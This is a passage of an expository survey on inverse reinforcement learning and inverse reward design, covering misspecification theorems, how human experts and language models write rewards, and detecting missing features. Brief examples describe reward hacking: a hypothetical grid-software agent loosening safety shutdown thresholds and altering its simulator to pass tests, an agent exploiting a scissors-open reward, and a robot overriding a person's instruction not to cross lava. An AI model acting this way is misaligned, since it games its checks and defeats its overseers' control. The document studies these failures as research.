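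The lemma from 2023 needs only a small change to work with this distance. The Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models recover a reward within ε of the truth exactly when the agent behaves as the model predicts for some reward within ε of the truth. For small ε, the error may therefore change the standardised reward from the first step by up to about 2ε times its length. For the optimality model, no misspecification meets the definition when ε is below a certain threshold, because rewards with the same optimal policies can already be that far apart.

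### Small mistakes and large errors

One would hope that if an agent behaves almost as the model predicts, the recovered reward is almost right. Skalse and Abate prove that this holds only if rewards that are far apart always lead to policies that are far apart, and that no continuous behavioural model has this property. (In a continuous model, a small change in the reward causes only a small change in the policy. Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy are both continuous.)

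Suppose a Boltzmann-rational robot with α = 1 chooses between two actions. If the first action is worth 0.01 more than the second, the robot takes it in 50.25% of runs. If it is worth 0.01 less, the robot takes it in 49.75% of runs. The distance between these two rewards is 1, the maximum, but even 10,000 runs would not reliably distinguish the two policies.

The observer has to exclude rewards that are small after standardisation. The rewards (100.01, 100) and (100, 100.01) are large, but they cause the same problem as very small rewards because most of their size is a constant that has no effect on behaviour. The observer also has to exclude very large rewards, because they produce almost deterministic policies. For instance, a Boltzmann-rational robot with α = 0.5 takes the first action more than 99.99% of the time whether its three actions are worth (10, 5, 0) or (10, 0, 5), and these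 rewards are 0.5 apart. Training often produces policies like this, from which the observer can easily tell which action the robot considers best but can learn very little about how it values the others.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also found that small, deliberately chosen biases in behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the recovered reward. However, they showed that under certain conditions the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the assumed model of behaviour. They tested their results on control tasks with simulated and human data.

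The main condition is strong log-concavity, which roughly means that the logarithm of the likelihood, as a function of the reward, has a single peak and at least a minimum curvature everywhere, so a small change in the data moves the peak only slightly. In the yard, the curvature is lower when the robot chooses the same move more consistently. If it moves down in 73% of runs and the observer records 74%, her estimate of the weight on grass changes by about 0.05. If it moves down in 98% of runs and she records 99%, her estimate changes by 0.7. The condition therefore fits agents whose choices vary better than it fits well-trained ones.

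Skalse and Abate object that Hong and her co-authors do not establish whether the condition normally holds, assume that a single reward fits the data best, and use the ordinary distance between rewards, which can be tiny even for opposite rewards. These criticisms of the guarantee are fair. But experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), which Skalse and Abate cite, suggest that better models of human behaviour help. In those experiments, wrong models led to large errors, which shrank as the models improved.

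### Nearly the right discount factor, nearly the right dynamics

In theory, the discount factor and the transition probabilities, or dynamics, cause the most trouble. In 2023, Skalse and Abate proved that if either is even slightly wrong, none of the standard models can guarantee a reward with the right optimal policies. Their 2024 theorems refute their earlier presumption that a nearly correct value would at least give a nearly correct reward. As long as actions affect where the agent goes, the observer cannot guarantee an error below 0.5, however close the assumed discount factor is to the true one. The same is true of the dynamics, even if the assumed and true dynamics differ for only one action in one state.

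The proof uses the ambiguity from the previous section. Two rewards can lead to the same policy under the agent's true discount factor but be almost 1 apart under another. The observer sees the same policy for both and so recovers the same reward, which must be at least about 0.5 from one of them. If she measures the error with the true discount factor instead, these two rewards are equivalent. However, the rewards that fit the policy under her wrong discount factor then include pairs almost 1 apart, and she may pick the wrong one.

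The large error comes from the small mistake combined with differences between rewards that had no effect as long as everything matched. These differences are largest for unusual rewards such as −179 followed by 200. With ordinary rewards, the error can grow gradually. In the example with the two goods, where the first is fixed at 1, assuming a discount factor of 0.51 instead of 0.5 would lower the inferred value of the later good only from 1.5 to 1.47. If the observer knows that the agent receives a reward for just one kind of transition, a wrong discount factor does not affect the optimal policies.

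This also explains how the Boltzmann model can be robust to several kinds of misspecification and still be highly sensitive to others. An error of any size in the assumed amount of noise leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Many errors in the assumed rule for choosing actions are harmless if the observer only wants to know the best policy in the same environment. But the model has no worst-case guarantee against even a tiny error in the discount factor or the dynamics.

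Skalse and Abate illustrate wrong assumptions about the dynamics with a robot on a grid that wraps around at its edges. On a slippery floor, a robot that tries to move right lands to the right, above right or below right with equal probability, and the other moves slip in the same way. One reward function might give 1 for each of the three rightward landings and −1 for each of the three leftward ones. Another might give −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for landing diagonally to the right, with the signs reversed on the left. On the slippery floor, both give an average of 1 for trying to move right, −1 for trying to move left and 0 for trying to move up or down, so they lead to the same policy. On a floor that isn't slippery, the robot would move right under the first reward function and left under the second. An observer who watches the robot on the slippery floor but assumes it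 never slips can therefore infer that landing directly to the right is rewarded more than landing directly to the left when the opposite is true.

Viano and colleagues (2021) studied how wrong dynamics affect maximum causal entropy IRL and proposed an algorithm that reduces the effects. They bounded the learner's loss of performance in terms of how much the assumed dynamics differ from the true ones. This bound is consistent with the worst-case theorems, because a learner can perform well even if its recovered reward is wrong.

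Someone who trained a policy in a simulator knows the dynamics exactly, which is an advantage over someone who studies people. She loses this advantage if she observes the policy on a real robot, because the real floor may be more slippery than the simulated one.

### Inferring the reward while the agent is still learning

An observer can model the training process instead of treating it as a source of error. A finished policy often shows only a small part of the environment, whereas an agent that is still learning makes mistakes and corrects them. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020) compare observing such an agent to watching a driver practise on a new circuit. Her early laps show how she reacts to dangerous situations that she later avoids.

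Jacq and colleagues had introduced this problem with a learner whose policy improves constantly. Since real learning has setbacks, Ramponi and colleagues instead assume that the learner changes its policy in the direction that increases its expected return fastest. Let θ be the parameters of the policy, such as the weights of a network. Let φ(θ) be its average feature counts, discounted if the learner discounts, so that its expected return is w · φ(θ). Each update then has the form

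θₜ₊₁ − θₜ = ηₜ Gₜ w

where ηₜ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and the matrix Gₜ contains the rate at which each feature count changes with each parameter. The observer looks for the weights w that make the two sides match as closely as possible over all updates. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, and it has an exact solution if the updates contain enough information to separate the features.

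In the example with the two doors, suppose a single parameter sets the probability p of going right. The expected return rises with this parameter at a rate of p(1 − p)(h − 1), where h is the value of the chest. At p = 1% and h = 10, the rate is positive, so the next update makes the robot slightly more likely to go right. An observer who knows the learning rate can use the size of the update to work out that the chest is worth 9 points more than the coin, even though the robot still takes the coin 99% of the time.

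This works only if the robot follows the true gradient, but a robot that has never been through the right door estimates the gradient from its own runs. With REINFORCE, a standard training rule that makes actions more probable in proportion to the reward that followed, each coin changes the parameter by −ηp. If the observer assumes this was a true gradient step, she estimates the chest's value at about 0. This is closer to the truth than the −3.6 she would get from the trained policy, but it is still wrong, because the robot's updates cannot contain information about a reward it never received.

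In the simplest version of their method, Ramponi and colleagues assume that the observer knows the policy parameters, the learning rates and the matrices Gₜ. In the version they consider realistic, which they call LOGEL, she has only the trajectories from each stage of learning. She first estimates each policy from the observed actions, then alternates between estimating the learning rates and the reward weights. She still has to know the reward features, the form of the policy and which trajectories came from which stage. She also cannot recover the scale of the reward, because the predicted updates stay the same if she doubles the weights and halves the learning rates. Once the learner reaches an optimal policy, the updates stop, so she gets no further evidence.

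Ramponi and colleagues also prove upper bounds on the error. If the observer estimates the matrices from n trajectories per policy, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Watching more updates reduces only one part of the bound. The other part comes from errors in the estimated gradients and shrinks only with more trajectories per policy, although it had no noticeable effect on the recovered weights in their experiments.

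Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, represent the reward with a neural network, so their method does not require known reward features. It also does not require knowledge of the structure of the learner's policy. However, it assumes that the learner uses REINFORCE with a small learning rate, and that the observer knows this rate and can observe all the learner's states and actions.

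A single trajectory is too little data to estimate a policy well, and by the next trajectory the policy has already changed. Sivakumar and colleagues therefore group B consecutive trajectories into a bundle and fit one policy to each bundle. They then train the reward network so that its rewards explain the changes from one fitted policy to the next. Larger bundles contain more data but mix policies that differ more. Their limit on the squared error of the fitted policy is

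4γ(B − 1)ε / (1 − γ) + 4L / (BT) + 2ε²(B − 1)²

where ε is now the largest change in the policy between consecutive trajectories, T is the length of a trajectory, and L grows with the number of policies under consideration and the confidence required. For example, with γ = 0.9, ε = 0.0001, T = 100 and L = 10, the limit is 0.07 for bundles of 10 trajectories and 0.36 for bundles of 100. The corresponding limit for a policy fitted to one trajectory is 0.2, so bundling helps only if the bundles are not too large. The derivation treats the policies in a bundle as independent, although each one develops from the one before.

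In the example with the doors, this method avoids the mistake about the chest because it fits rewards only to the states that the learner visited. The data therefore do not determine the chest's value, and the network's prediction for it is a guess. However, a gradient step in the learner's network generally does not correspond to one in the observer's network, so even a perfectly fitted sequence of policies may not change in the way the update rule predicts. In experiments on simple motion-planning problems, Sivakumar and colleagues found that the method recovered the reward effectively.

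A developer who has saved copies of the policy during training can avoid most of these estimates. She has the parameters and learning rates, and if her training used a more complicated update rule than plain gradient ascent, she can put that rule into the model. She still recovers only the written reward, so she also needs a designer model to estimate what Alice intended.

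## How well designers choose rewards

The designer model is an assumption about people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward the better the behaviour it produces in the training environment. This assumption has four parts:

1. She can tell good behaviour from bad in the training environment.
2. She can predict, or gets to observe, what each reward produces there.
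3. She chooses rewards that produce better behaviour more often.
4. Her errors are random and independent of one another.

"Inverse Reward Design" did not test any of this on people, and it left biased errors and studies of human designers to future work. Others have since studied how designers write rewards, but not to test IRD.

### Rewards for self-driving cars

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 publications that apply reinforcement learning to driving. They could calculate the return of a whole trip for nine of these. They compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. Presumably everyone prefers the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions give the car that crashes a higher return.

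They also calculated how many kilometres a car would have to drive per crash before each reward favoured driving over staying parked. Suppose a reward gives 10 for a completed trip, −20 for a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and 0 for staying parked. Driving breaks even at two completed trips per crash. If a trip is 10 km long, that is one crash every 25 km. None of the nine rewards requires safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. The strictest would accept 2,000 times as many crashes as that. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where real safety standards do not apply.)

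The researchers who wrote these rewards surely do not prefer crashing to staying at home, but the designer model can explain how they came to write them. Eight of the research teams described their process to Knox and colleagues. All eight had chosen a linear reward, trained a car on it, and adjusted the reward until the car drove satisfactorily. They judged each reward by the behaviour it led to, as IRD assumes. If the trained car drives acceptably, the designer has no reason to check whether her reward is higher for a crash than for staying parked.

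However, "satisfactorily" is a weaker standard than "well". A research team may accept a car that still crashes often because it crashes less than earlier ones. An observer who assumes the accepted behaviour is nearly the best the team could hope for will conclude that the team does not mind crashes much.

### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, and 92% of them had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then observed 30 experts, mostly doctoral students, designing a reward for a version of Singh and colleagues' world of food and water. The goal was again to keep the agent from being hungry, this time in runs of 200 steps. Each participant had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward for each of the four combinations of hunger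 and thirst. The designers of the ten best agents received a bonus.

Each training run placed food and water in two randomly chosen corners of the grid. Booth and colleagues called a reward valid for a layout if a planner that used it kept the agent fed as well as a planner that used the goal itself. Of the 30 final rewards, 25 were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 were valid when they were in opposite corners. Participants tried about four different rewards on average and there were 12 layouts, so many participants probably saw few of the hard ones. Booth and colleagues regard the results as support for IRD, since the rewards worked in some layouts and failed in others that the designer also cared about.

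The experts' errors were partly systematic. In 83% of the sessions, the expert chose the numbers by ranking how good each state was, without considering how the rewards would add up over time. Only 30% of the experts mentioned that rewards accumulate. One participant ranked being neither hungry nor thirsty as best, followed by being only hungry, being only thirsty, and being both. The resulting reward gave the agent 0.3 for every step on which it was hungry but not thirsty, and the optimal policy for this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever.

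An observer who works out the optimal policy for this reward and applies IRD will conclude that the participant wanted an agent that drinks all day. For a designer who thinks this way, the reward numbers are better evidence than the behaviour because they show which states she considers good, but IRD does not use them in this way. Booth and colleagues tested validity with a planner, not with the agent the participant had watched, so the trained agent may have behaved better than the optimal policy. If it did, the observer would do better to use the trained policy.

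### A good reward for a limited learner

Some rewards look wrong because the designer has adapted them to the learner. Singh and colleagues found that the best reward for a learner with limited abilities can differ from the designer's own objective, as with the penalty for thirst. Booth and colleagues give the full reward that performed best in that experiment:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
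| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The designer's objective treats both entries in the bottom row as equally good. The numbers in the table are simply the ones that made this learner eat most often, so someone who read them as her values would wrongly think she wanted a fed agent to be thirsty. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) notes that a different reward can also make up for things the agent cannot observe.

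Designers often add hints, which are rewards for behaviour they expect to help. Of the 19 driving publications, 13 did this, for example by rewarding the car for staying near the centre of its lane or for not changing lanes. Knox and colleagues studied eight of these closely, and none of them separated the hints from the outcomes the designers wanted. In the study by Booth and colleagues, 97% of the experts added hints even though every available algorithm could learn from the goal alone.

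*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) gives an extreme example in which the designer recalculates the reward as the learner improves. The first reward gives the worst action the lowest possible value and every other action the highest. The next reward gives the two worst actions the lowest value, and so on. Each reward is useful at its stage, but the first one gives the second-worst action the same value as the best.

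IRD can allow for all this, because it evaluates a written reward only by the behaviour it produces. But the observer has to use the right model of the learner. Knox and colleagues discuss the argument that if a car still drives badly, a large penalty for crashing can teach it never to move. Suppose a safe trip is worth 10 to Alice, a trip with a crash −100, and staying parked 0. Her car crashes on half of its early trips. If she writes −100 for a crash, the early trips average a reward of −45 and the car learns to stay parked. If she writes −5, they average 2.5, so the car keeps driving and eventually learns to drive safely. Writing −5 is the better choice, although it understates how bad a crash is by a factor of 20.

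An observer who repeats this training finds that −5 leads to safe driving and −100 to a parked car. Alice would almost certainly write −5 whether her true penalty for a crash is 5 points or 100, so her choice is no evidence for either value. An observer who assumes a perfect planner can misread the choice, as with the chest that the robot never found. A perfect planner might take more risks with −5 than with −100, and the observer would then think that Alice chose the risky driving.

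Experiments by Booth and colleagues suggest that such mistakes matter in practice. They trained the same type of learner with 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agent stayed fed. The rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07. One reward kept the agent fed for about 47 steps per run at 0.8, but for only about 6 at 0.99. An observer who assumes the wrong discount factor may therefore mistake a designer's good choice of reward for a bad one.

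Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of the 22 experts they could assess had "overfit" their rewards, meaning that one of the expert's earlier rewards did better than the final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. A difference of only about four steps in a 200-step run was enough to count, though some differences were much larger. The test did not use the algorithm and settings each expert had chosen, so it does not show that the experts picked the wrong reward for their own learner. An expert who fits her reward closely to her own learner is doing what the designer model assumes.

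### Rewards drafted by language models

Language models now write many rewards for simulated robots. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares several methods that use language models this way. In one of these, Eureka, a language model writes several rewards as code, and the system trains a policy on each. The system keeps the reward whose policy scores highest on a benchmark, and the language model revises that reward using statistics from training. In one round on a button-pressing task, the best of eight rewards led to success in 89% of attempts and the worst in none.

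The "designer" here is a language model that determines which rewards are available, together with a benchmark that determines which one is chosen. The system always takes the reward with the highest score, so its final selection is more consistent than a person's and corresponds to a very large β. But an observer who runs IRD on this selection can at best infer what the benchmark measures. To infer what people wanted, she needs another designer model for whoever wrote the benchmark.

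She also has to sum the normalising constant over only the eight rewards on offer. If all eight lead to the same behaviour, the selection is no evidence about what anyone wanted. But the constant is easy to calculate, because it has only eight terms and the system has already trained a policy for each.

Benchmark scores can be a poor guide to what people want. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports ratings by two of its researchers, who watched videos of trained robots. Their ratings of whether a robot had completed its task correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 on a set of robot-arm tasks, but at only 0.36 on patient-care tasks and 0.26 on humanoid tasks. Nine of 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. One robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point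 pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

The raters could not see this force in a video, which is a problem for the assumption that a designer recognises good behaviour. The two raters' judgements correlated at 0.83 on task completion, but only at 0.54 on whether the robot did the task in the way they expected. These figures are rough because there were only two raters. Mindermann and colleagues hold that people are much better at judging behaviour than at designing rewards, but they used simulated designers. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), which proposes a way to measure how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences, warns that the measure can mislead if people's stated preferences do not reflect what they really believe.

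Language models also make systematic errors when they design rewards. In *Causal Reward World Models*, Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026) describe reward terms that sound relevant but do not help. For a task with scissors, a language model added a reward for the scissors being open. The agent held them slightly open and collected this reward without completing the task. For lifting a pot, a language model may reward the pot's speed, which makes learning unstable. These mistakes come from word associations, so the same language model will probably repeat them on similar tasks.

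A designer who watches the agent can catch the mistake with the scissors. Yang and colleagues instead give the language model a map of which quantities affect which others, so that it can write a reward in one attempt without feedback from training. They report that this works as well as the best methods that revise their rewards. But if no one looks at the behaviour before settling on the reward, an observer who uses IRD has to assume that the language model predicted the behaviour correctly.

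### Designers who write for a reader

The designer model leaves out designers who choose a reward to teach the robot something, knowing that it will draw inferences. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) studies the same possibility for demonstrations. A literal human just does the task well, whereas a pedagogic human chooses the demonstration that teaches the robot most. A robot is likewise called literal or pedagogic depending on which kind of human it assumes it is learning from.

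Suppose a robot has to infer whether it may walk on the grass, and initially considers yes and no equally likely. If grass is allowed, a literal human takes the grass or the pavement with equal probability, while a pedagogic human always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both take the pavement. The robot sees the human take the pavement. If it assumes she is literal, it now gives a probability of 1/3 to grass being allowed, and if it assumes she is pedagogic, it gives 0. A robot that wrongly assumes she is literal is only less certain than it could be, whereas the opposite mistake makes it certain that grass is forbidden when it may be allowed.

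Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds whenever the human and the robot share the same payoff. Let U(human, robot) be that payoff. Then:

U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic)

The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot is the best response to a pedagogic human. The second holds because a pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal human does. The third holds because the literal robot is the best response to a literal human. So wrongly assuming that the human is literal never gives a worse result than wrongly assuming that she is teaching.

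They then used demonstrations by 60 people in a grid with three colours of tile, each either safe or dangerous. Wrongly assuming that people were teaching was again the worse mistake, as a pedagogic robot with literal people identified the dangerous colours significantly less well than a literal robot with people who were trying to teach. More surprisingly, the literal robot did slightly, though not significantly, better than the pedagogic robot even with people who were trying to teach. Milli and Dragan found evidence that people differ in how much they teach, which hurts the pedagogic robot more. Estimating how pedagogic each person was did not help. They also showed that a model can predict people's behaviour better and still lead to worse inferences about what they want.

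For written rewards, the corresponding mistake would be to assume that Alice mentions every danger she cares about. Suppose an observer thinks that if Alice minded lava, there is a 95% chance she would have penalised it. The missing penalty then multiplies the odds that lava is harmless by 20. But if Alice never thought of lava, the missing penalty is no evidence that it is harmless. The opposite mistake, ignoring a penalty she wrote on purpose, leaves the robot uncertain about lava, so at worst it takes some detours or asks unnecessary questions.

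### Overconfidence and repeated mistakes

Even if a designer's errors are random, the observer has to know how common they are. Suppose Alice intends w3, under which grass is no worse than dirt, and can write only w1 or w3. With β = 1, she writes w1 by mistake 12% of the time. An observer who sees w1 and also assumes β = 1 favours w1 over w3 by a factor of 7.4. One who assumes β = 10 favours it by a factor of about 485 million. β acts as a number of demonstrations, so the second observer in effect counts Alice's one choice ten times.

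Mindermann and colleagues warn that a low β is inefficient and a high β can lead to overfitting, and they expect β to need tuning for each application. In their experiments, the simulated designers had exactly the β that the inference assumed, so the experiments do not show how much a wrong value would worsen the inference. The studies by Knox, Booth and their colleagues do not estimate β either.

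More data corrects random errors but not systematic ones. Suppose Alice writes a reward for each of ten environments like the first. If her errors are random, she will write w3 in about nine of them and w1 in one. With β = 1, this favours w3, the reward she intends, by a factor of about 9 million. But if she habitually penalises grass, she will write w1 in all ten, which favours w1 by a factor of 485 million. Assuming β = 0.1 would reduce this factor to 7.4, but it would grow to 55 with another ten environments, so a lower β only delays the wrong conclusion. The observer needs a model of the habit itself to avoid that conclusion, such as a model of the experts' tendency to rank states without adding up rewards.

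### When a crude model is still an improvement

A defender of IRD can reply that taking the written reward literally also assumes a model of the designer, in which she chose every weight correctly, even for terrain she never considered. The seven rewards that favour crashing over parking show how badly this assumption can fail. In Alice's example, no value of β separates w1 from w2, so an observer with the wrong β is still uncertain about lava. The main benefit of IRD therefore does not depend on accurately estimating how often designers make mistakes.

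The benefit of inverse reward design (IRD) depends on the designer having approved behaviour that was good, and on the observer knowing what that behaviour was. The intended reward must also be among the candidates, and caution must lose less reward than the mistakes it prevents. The user studies in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* met most of these conditions. Participants could check their robot's behaviour against the desired behaviour, and IRD lowered regret. In experiments with simulated designers, He and Dragan also found that the posterior mean did significantly better than the written reward.

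A literal reading can be better when the designer thought about the weights, because IRD ignores deliberate choices such as a −8 for lava. Both readings fail for the expert whose reward makes an agent drink forever, if the learner finds the optimal policy. A literal robot drinks because that maximizes its reward, and an IRD robot drinks because it infers that the expert wanted it to.

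## What the designer had in view: training environment, features and candidate rewards

An observer who uses inverse reward design (IRD) has to supply four things that the designer's written reward does not contain: the environment she wrote it for, the features that may matter, the rewards she could have written and the rewards she could have intended. The observer can get any of these wrong, even if the designer chooses exactly as the model assumes.

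### A terrain the designer never tested

In the example with routes A and B, Alice's choice of w1 left a probability of 0.45 on w2, the reward that penalises lava. Suppose the observer wrongly believes that the training environment also had a route C, with 2 dirt cells and 1 lava cell. With β = 1, her calculation becomes:

| Weights (dirt, grass, lava) | Return of A | Return of B | Return of C | Robot takes | Chance that Alice writes w1 | Posterior |
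|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 = (−1, −3, 0) | −6 | −8 | −2 | C | 0.496 | 0.49 |
| w2 = (−1, −3, −8) | −6 | −8 | −10 | A | 0.018 | 0.02 |
| w3 = (−1, −1, 0) | −6 | −4 | −2 | C | 0.496 | 0.49 |

In this imagined environment, w1 sends the robot across the lava. If Alice minded lava, writing w1 would have earned her four points less than writing w2, so the observer concludes that she almost certainly doesn't mind it. The observer also loses the evidence about grass, because w1 and w3 now lead to the same route, and the probability of w3 rises from 0.10 to 0.49.

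A robot with this posterior is confident that lava is harmless. The probability of w2 is below the 5% cutoff from the off-switch example, so the robot should cross the lava even if Alice tells it not to. Worst-case planning offers some protection, since 100 samples from the posterior would include w2 about 83% of the time. But with β = 2, the probability of w2 falls to 0.0003, and 100 samples would include it only about 3% of the time.

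This mistake is easy to make. A training program may generate thousands of maps while Alice watches only ten, so lava may appear in the training log without having influenced her choice of reward.

The opposite error is to leave out something she did consider. If Alice watched the robot cross lava and was satisfied, w2 should have a probability of 0.02, but an observer who doesn't know about route C keeps it at 0.45. A worst-case planner then loses 4 points whenever it meets lava, because it takes a detour over six dirt cells. The detour is unnecessary, but the loss is fairly small, and Alice can see and correct the behaviour. The same omission is more dangerous if she saw the lava and deliberately wrote w2. The probability of w2 should then be 0.98, but if the observer keeps it at 0.45, a robot that maximises expected reward would still cross the lava.

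The observer can sometimes detect a wrongly declared environment by comparing the written reward with the trained policy. In the imagined environment, w1 leads to route C, but Alice's robot took route A, so either route C did not exist or training never found it. An observer who uses only the policy misses this contradiction. She assumes C was available, so the robot seems to her to be avoiding lava, and she gives w2 a probability of 0.98. The comparison doesn't help if the lava maps were in the training set but Alice never looked at them.

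### When the written reward does not depend on the environment

IRD requires the training environment because it assumes the designer fitted her reward to it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) instead assumes that the written reward is independent of the environment, given the intended reward. In that paper, the environment is the one in which the agent acts, and the designer specifies the reward before the agent learns about that environment.

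They compare two kinds of ignorance. A policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes is useless but mostly harmless. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained network falls over and stays there. A highly capable robot that maximises an arbitrary reward is much worse, because it may rearrange the world into a state that people would hate. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V somewhere between these two levels. They then prove a lower bound on how much information about the intended reward the written one must contain to keep performance above V:

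information ≥ D(V, ε) / p

Here p is the highest expected probability with which a capable agent can bring about any one outcome. ε is the average true value of pursuing the best uninformed reward, plus half its standard deviation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V and ε, and it grows as ε approaches zero. With V = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the written reward must contain at least 2.3 million bits of information about the intended reward.

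The division by p comes from the independence assumption. The designer doesn't know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach, so her reward has to cover a long list of alternatives rather than identify a single safe outcome. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. If its reward counts outages and passed simulation tests, the agent might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and modify the simulator so that its code still passes. The designer can rule out any failure she thinks of, but there are too many to list.

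In the training environment, IRD's assumption removes this difficulty. A designer who knows which outcomes are reachable can choose a reward that leads to a good one, so p can be as high as 1. The lower bound then falls to 2.3 bits, though 2.3 bits may not be enough. But the designer has not fitted her reward to the new places where the robot is deployed. The two assumptions are compatible because one can hold in training and the other in deployment.

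Uncertainty alone does not let IRD avoid the bound, because the posterior mean is itself a fixed reward derived from what Alice wrote, and the theorem covers a robot that maximises it. IRD can do better only because its candidate rewards generalise. One weight applies to every dirt cell, whereas the theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues argue that even when groups of outcomes have equal value, the bound can stay just as large if the outcomes in a group tend to be reachable or unreachable together. Outcomes seem less likely to be linked in this way for Alice's robot, which can find some dirt route in most yards, than for software that runs a grid.

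If the written reward were also independent of the training environment, the inference would change. Suppose a designer writes the weights she intends 80% of the time and each of the other two sets 10% of the time. When she writes w1, the probability that she intended w2 is 10%, whether or not she has ever seen lava. The observer could no longer go wrong by misdescribing the training environment, but also couldn't discount the 0 for lava on the grounds that Alice never encountered any. The experts who chose their numbers by ranking states may have been closer to this kind of designer than to the one IRD assumes.

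Marklund and colleagues suggest two remedies. The first is to limit how hard the agent optimises. They prove that even a written reward containing very little information can then improve on an uninformed policy, provided some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. The second is to let the designer revise the reward as the agent acts, which makes the reward depend on the environment.

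### Features that cannot express the intended reward

The candidate rewards can generalise wrongly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that IRD will not perform well unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the intended reward. Their example is a robot that represents terrain by its red, green and blue values.

In Lavaland, the targets are yellow, the grass is green, the dirt is brown and the lava is red. Yellow light is a mixture of red and green, so if the reward is linear in the colour values, with no constant term, a pure yellow cell must be worth as much as a pure red cell plus a pure green one. If Alice wants 10 for the target and −3 for grass, lava must be worth 13. The observer infers this without having seen any lava, and more evidence about targets and grass only makes her surer of it. If brown is 0.6 parts red and 0.4 parts green, the same reward makes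 dirt worth 6.6, but Alice wants −1. No linear reward on these colours can therefore fit all three familiar terrains.

A posterior does not reveal this kind of failure, because Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with one another. Their probabilities add up to 1 even if all of them are bad. If one bad candidate fits the observations slightly better than the others, its advantage grows as observations accumulate, until it has almost all of the probability.

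For example, suppose Alice doesn't mind grass but wants the robot to keep away from a sandpit where children play, and the observer has no feature for sandpits. Alice can write only w1 or w3, and the observer considers only these two candidates. She writes a reward for each of twelve environments like the first. In seven of them the grass route passes a sandpit, so she writes w1 to make the robot go round. In the other five she writes w3. With β = 1, each choice again favours the matching candidate by a factor of 7.4. Alice chose w1 two more times than w3, which favours w1 by a factor of about 55, so the observer is 98% sure that she dislikes grass.

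Although w1 is the observer's favoured candidate, it fits the data poorly. A designer who intended w1 would write w3 by mistake in only 12% of environments, and the chance of five or more such mistakes in twelve is below 1%. The observer can discover this by checking how well w1 predicts the designer's choices, as well as how it compares with the alternative. She can also stop assuming that β is 1. The best fit for w1 is at β = 0.17, which lowers its posterior from 98% to 66%. A designer with such a low β appears careless, but may be choosing carefully for reasons the observer's features cannot express.

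### Detecting that no candidate fits

Robots that learn from people's movements can use the same signal. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) infer both a person's reward and how noisy her behaviour is. They call the inverse of this noise the robot's situational confidence. Confidence is high for a candidate reward that explains a demonstration well. If every candidate can explain the demonstration only as nearly random behaviour, confidence is low for all of them, and the robot can ask for clarification or ignore the input. This works only if all the candidates have the same overall scale, because scale and noise are otherwise indistinguishable.

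Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When the participants tried to protect the laptop, the robot became highly confident in the correct reward in ten of the twelve demonstrations. The robot had no feature for the cup's distance from a participant's body, and when participants tried to keep the cup away from themselves, it spread its probability over all the candidate rewards at the lowest levels of confidence.

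Two further tests showed how the signal can fail. From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred that people wanted to protect the laptop. Other participants took a shorter path past the laptop, and the robot became less confident when it used all twelve demonstrations. In the final test, people tried to keep the cup close to the table, which the robot did have a feature for. According to that feature, the best demonstration moves the cup straight down to the table and keeps it there, but most people lowered it gradually. A single demonstration did not clearly identify the correct reward, though all twelve together did. Low confidence can mean that a feature is missing, or only that people do not behave as the model expects.

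Bobu and colleagues also applied the idea to physical corrections. If a person pushes the arm in a direction that efficiently changes a known feature, the robot treats the push as meaningful. A sideways push that happens to bring the arm slightly closer to the table probably has another purpose. In one example, a person kept turning the cup upright, but the robot's only feature was distance from the table. With a fixed noise level, the robot learned false weights for that distance and its path began to oscillate, whereas it mostly ignored the corrections when it used estimated confidence.

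They caution that the more flexible the candidates are, the more easily one of them will explain an unrelated input. The robot then needs many varied inputs before it can tell that no single candidate explains them all. This is a serious limitation for IRD, where the observer may have only one written reward. In the first example, w1 is an ordinary choice, and the observer could not tell from it that Alice was worried about a sandpit. Rewards for several environments, or repeated queries, give the observer a better chance.

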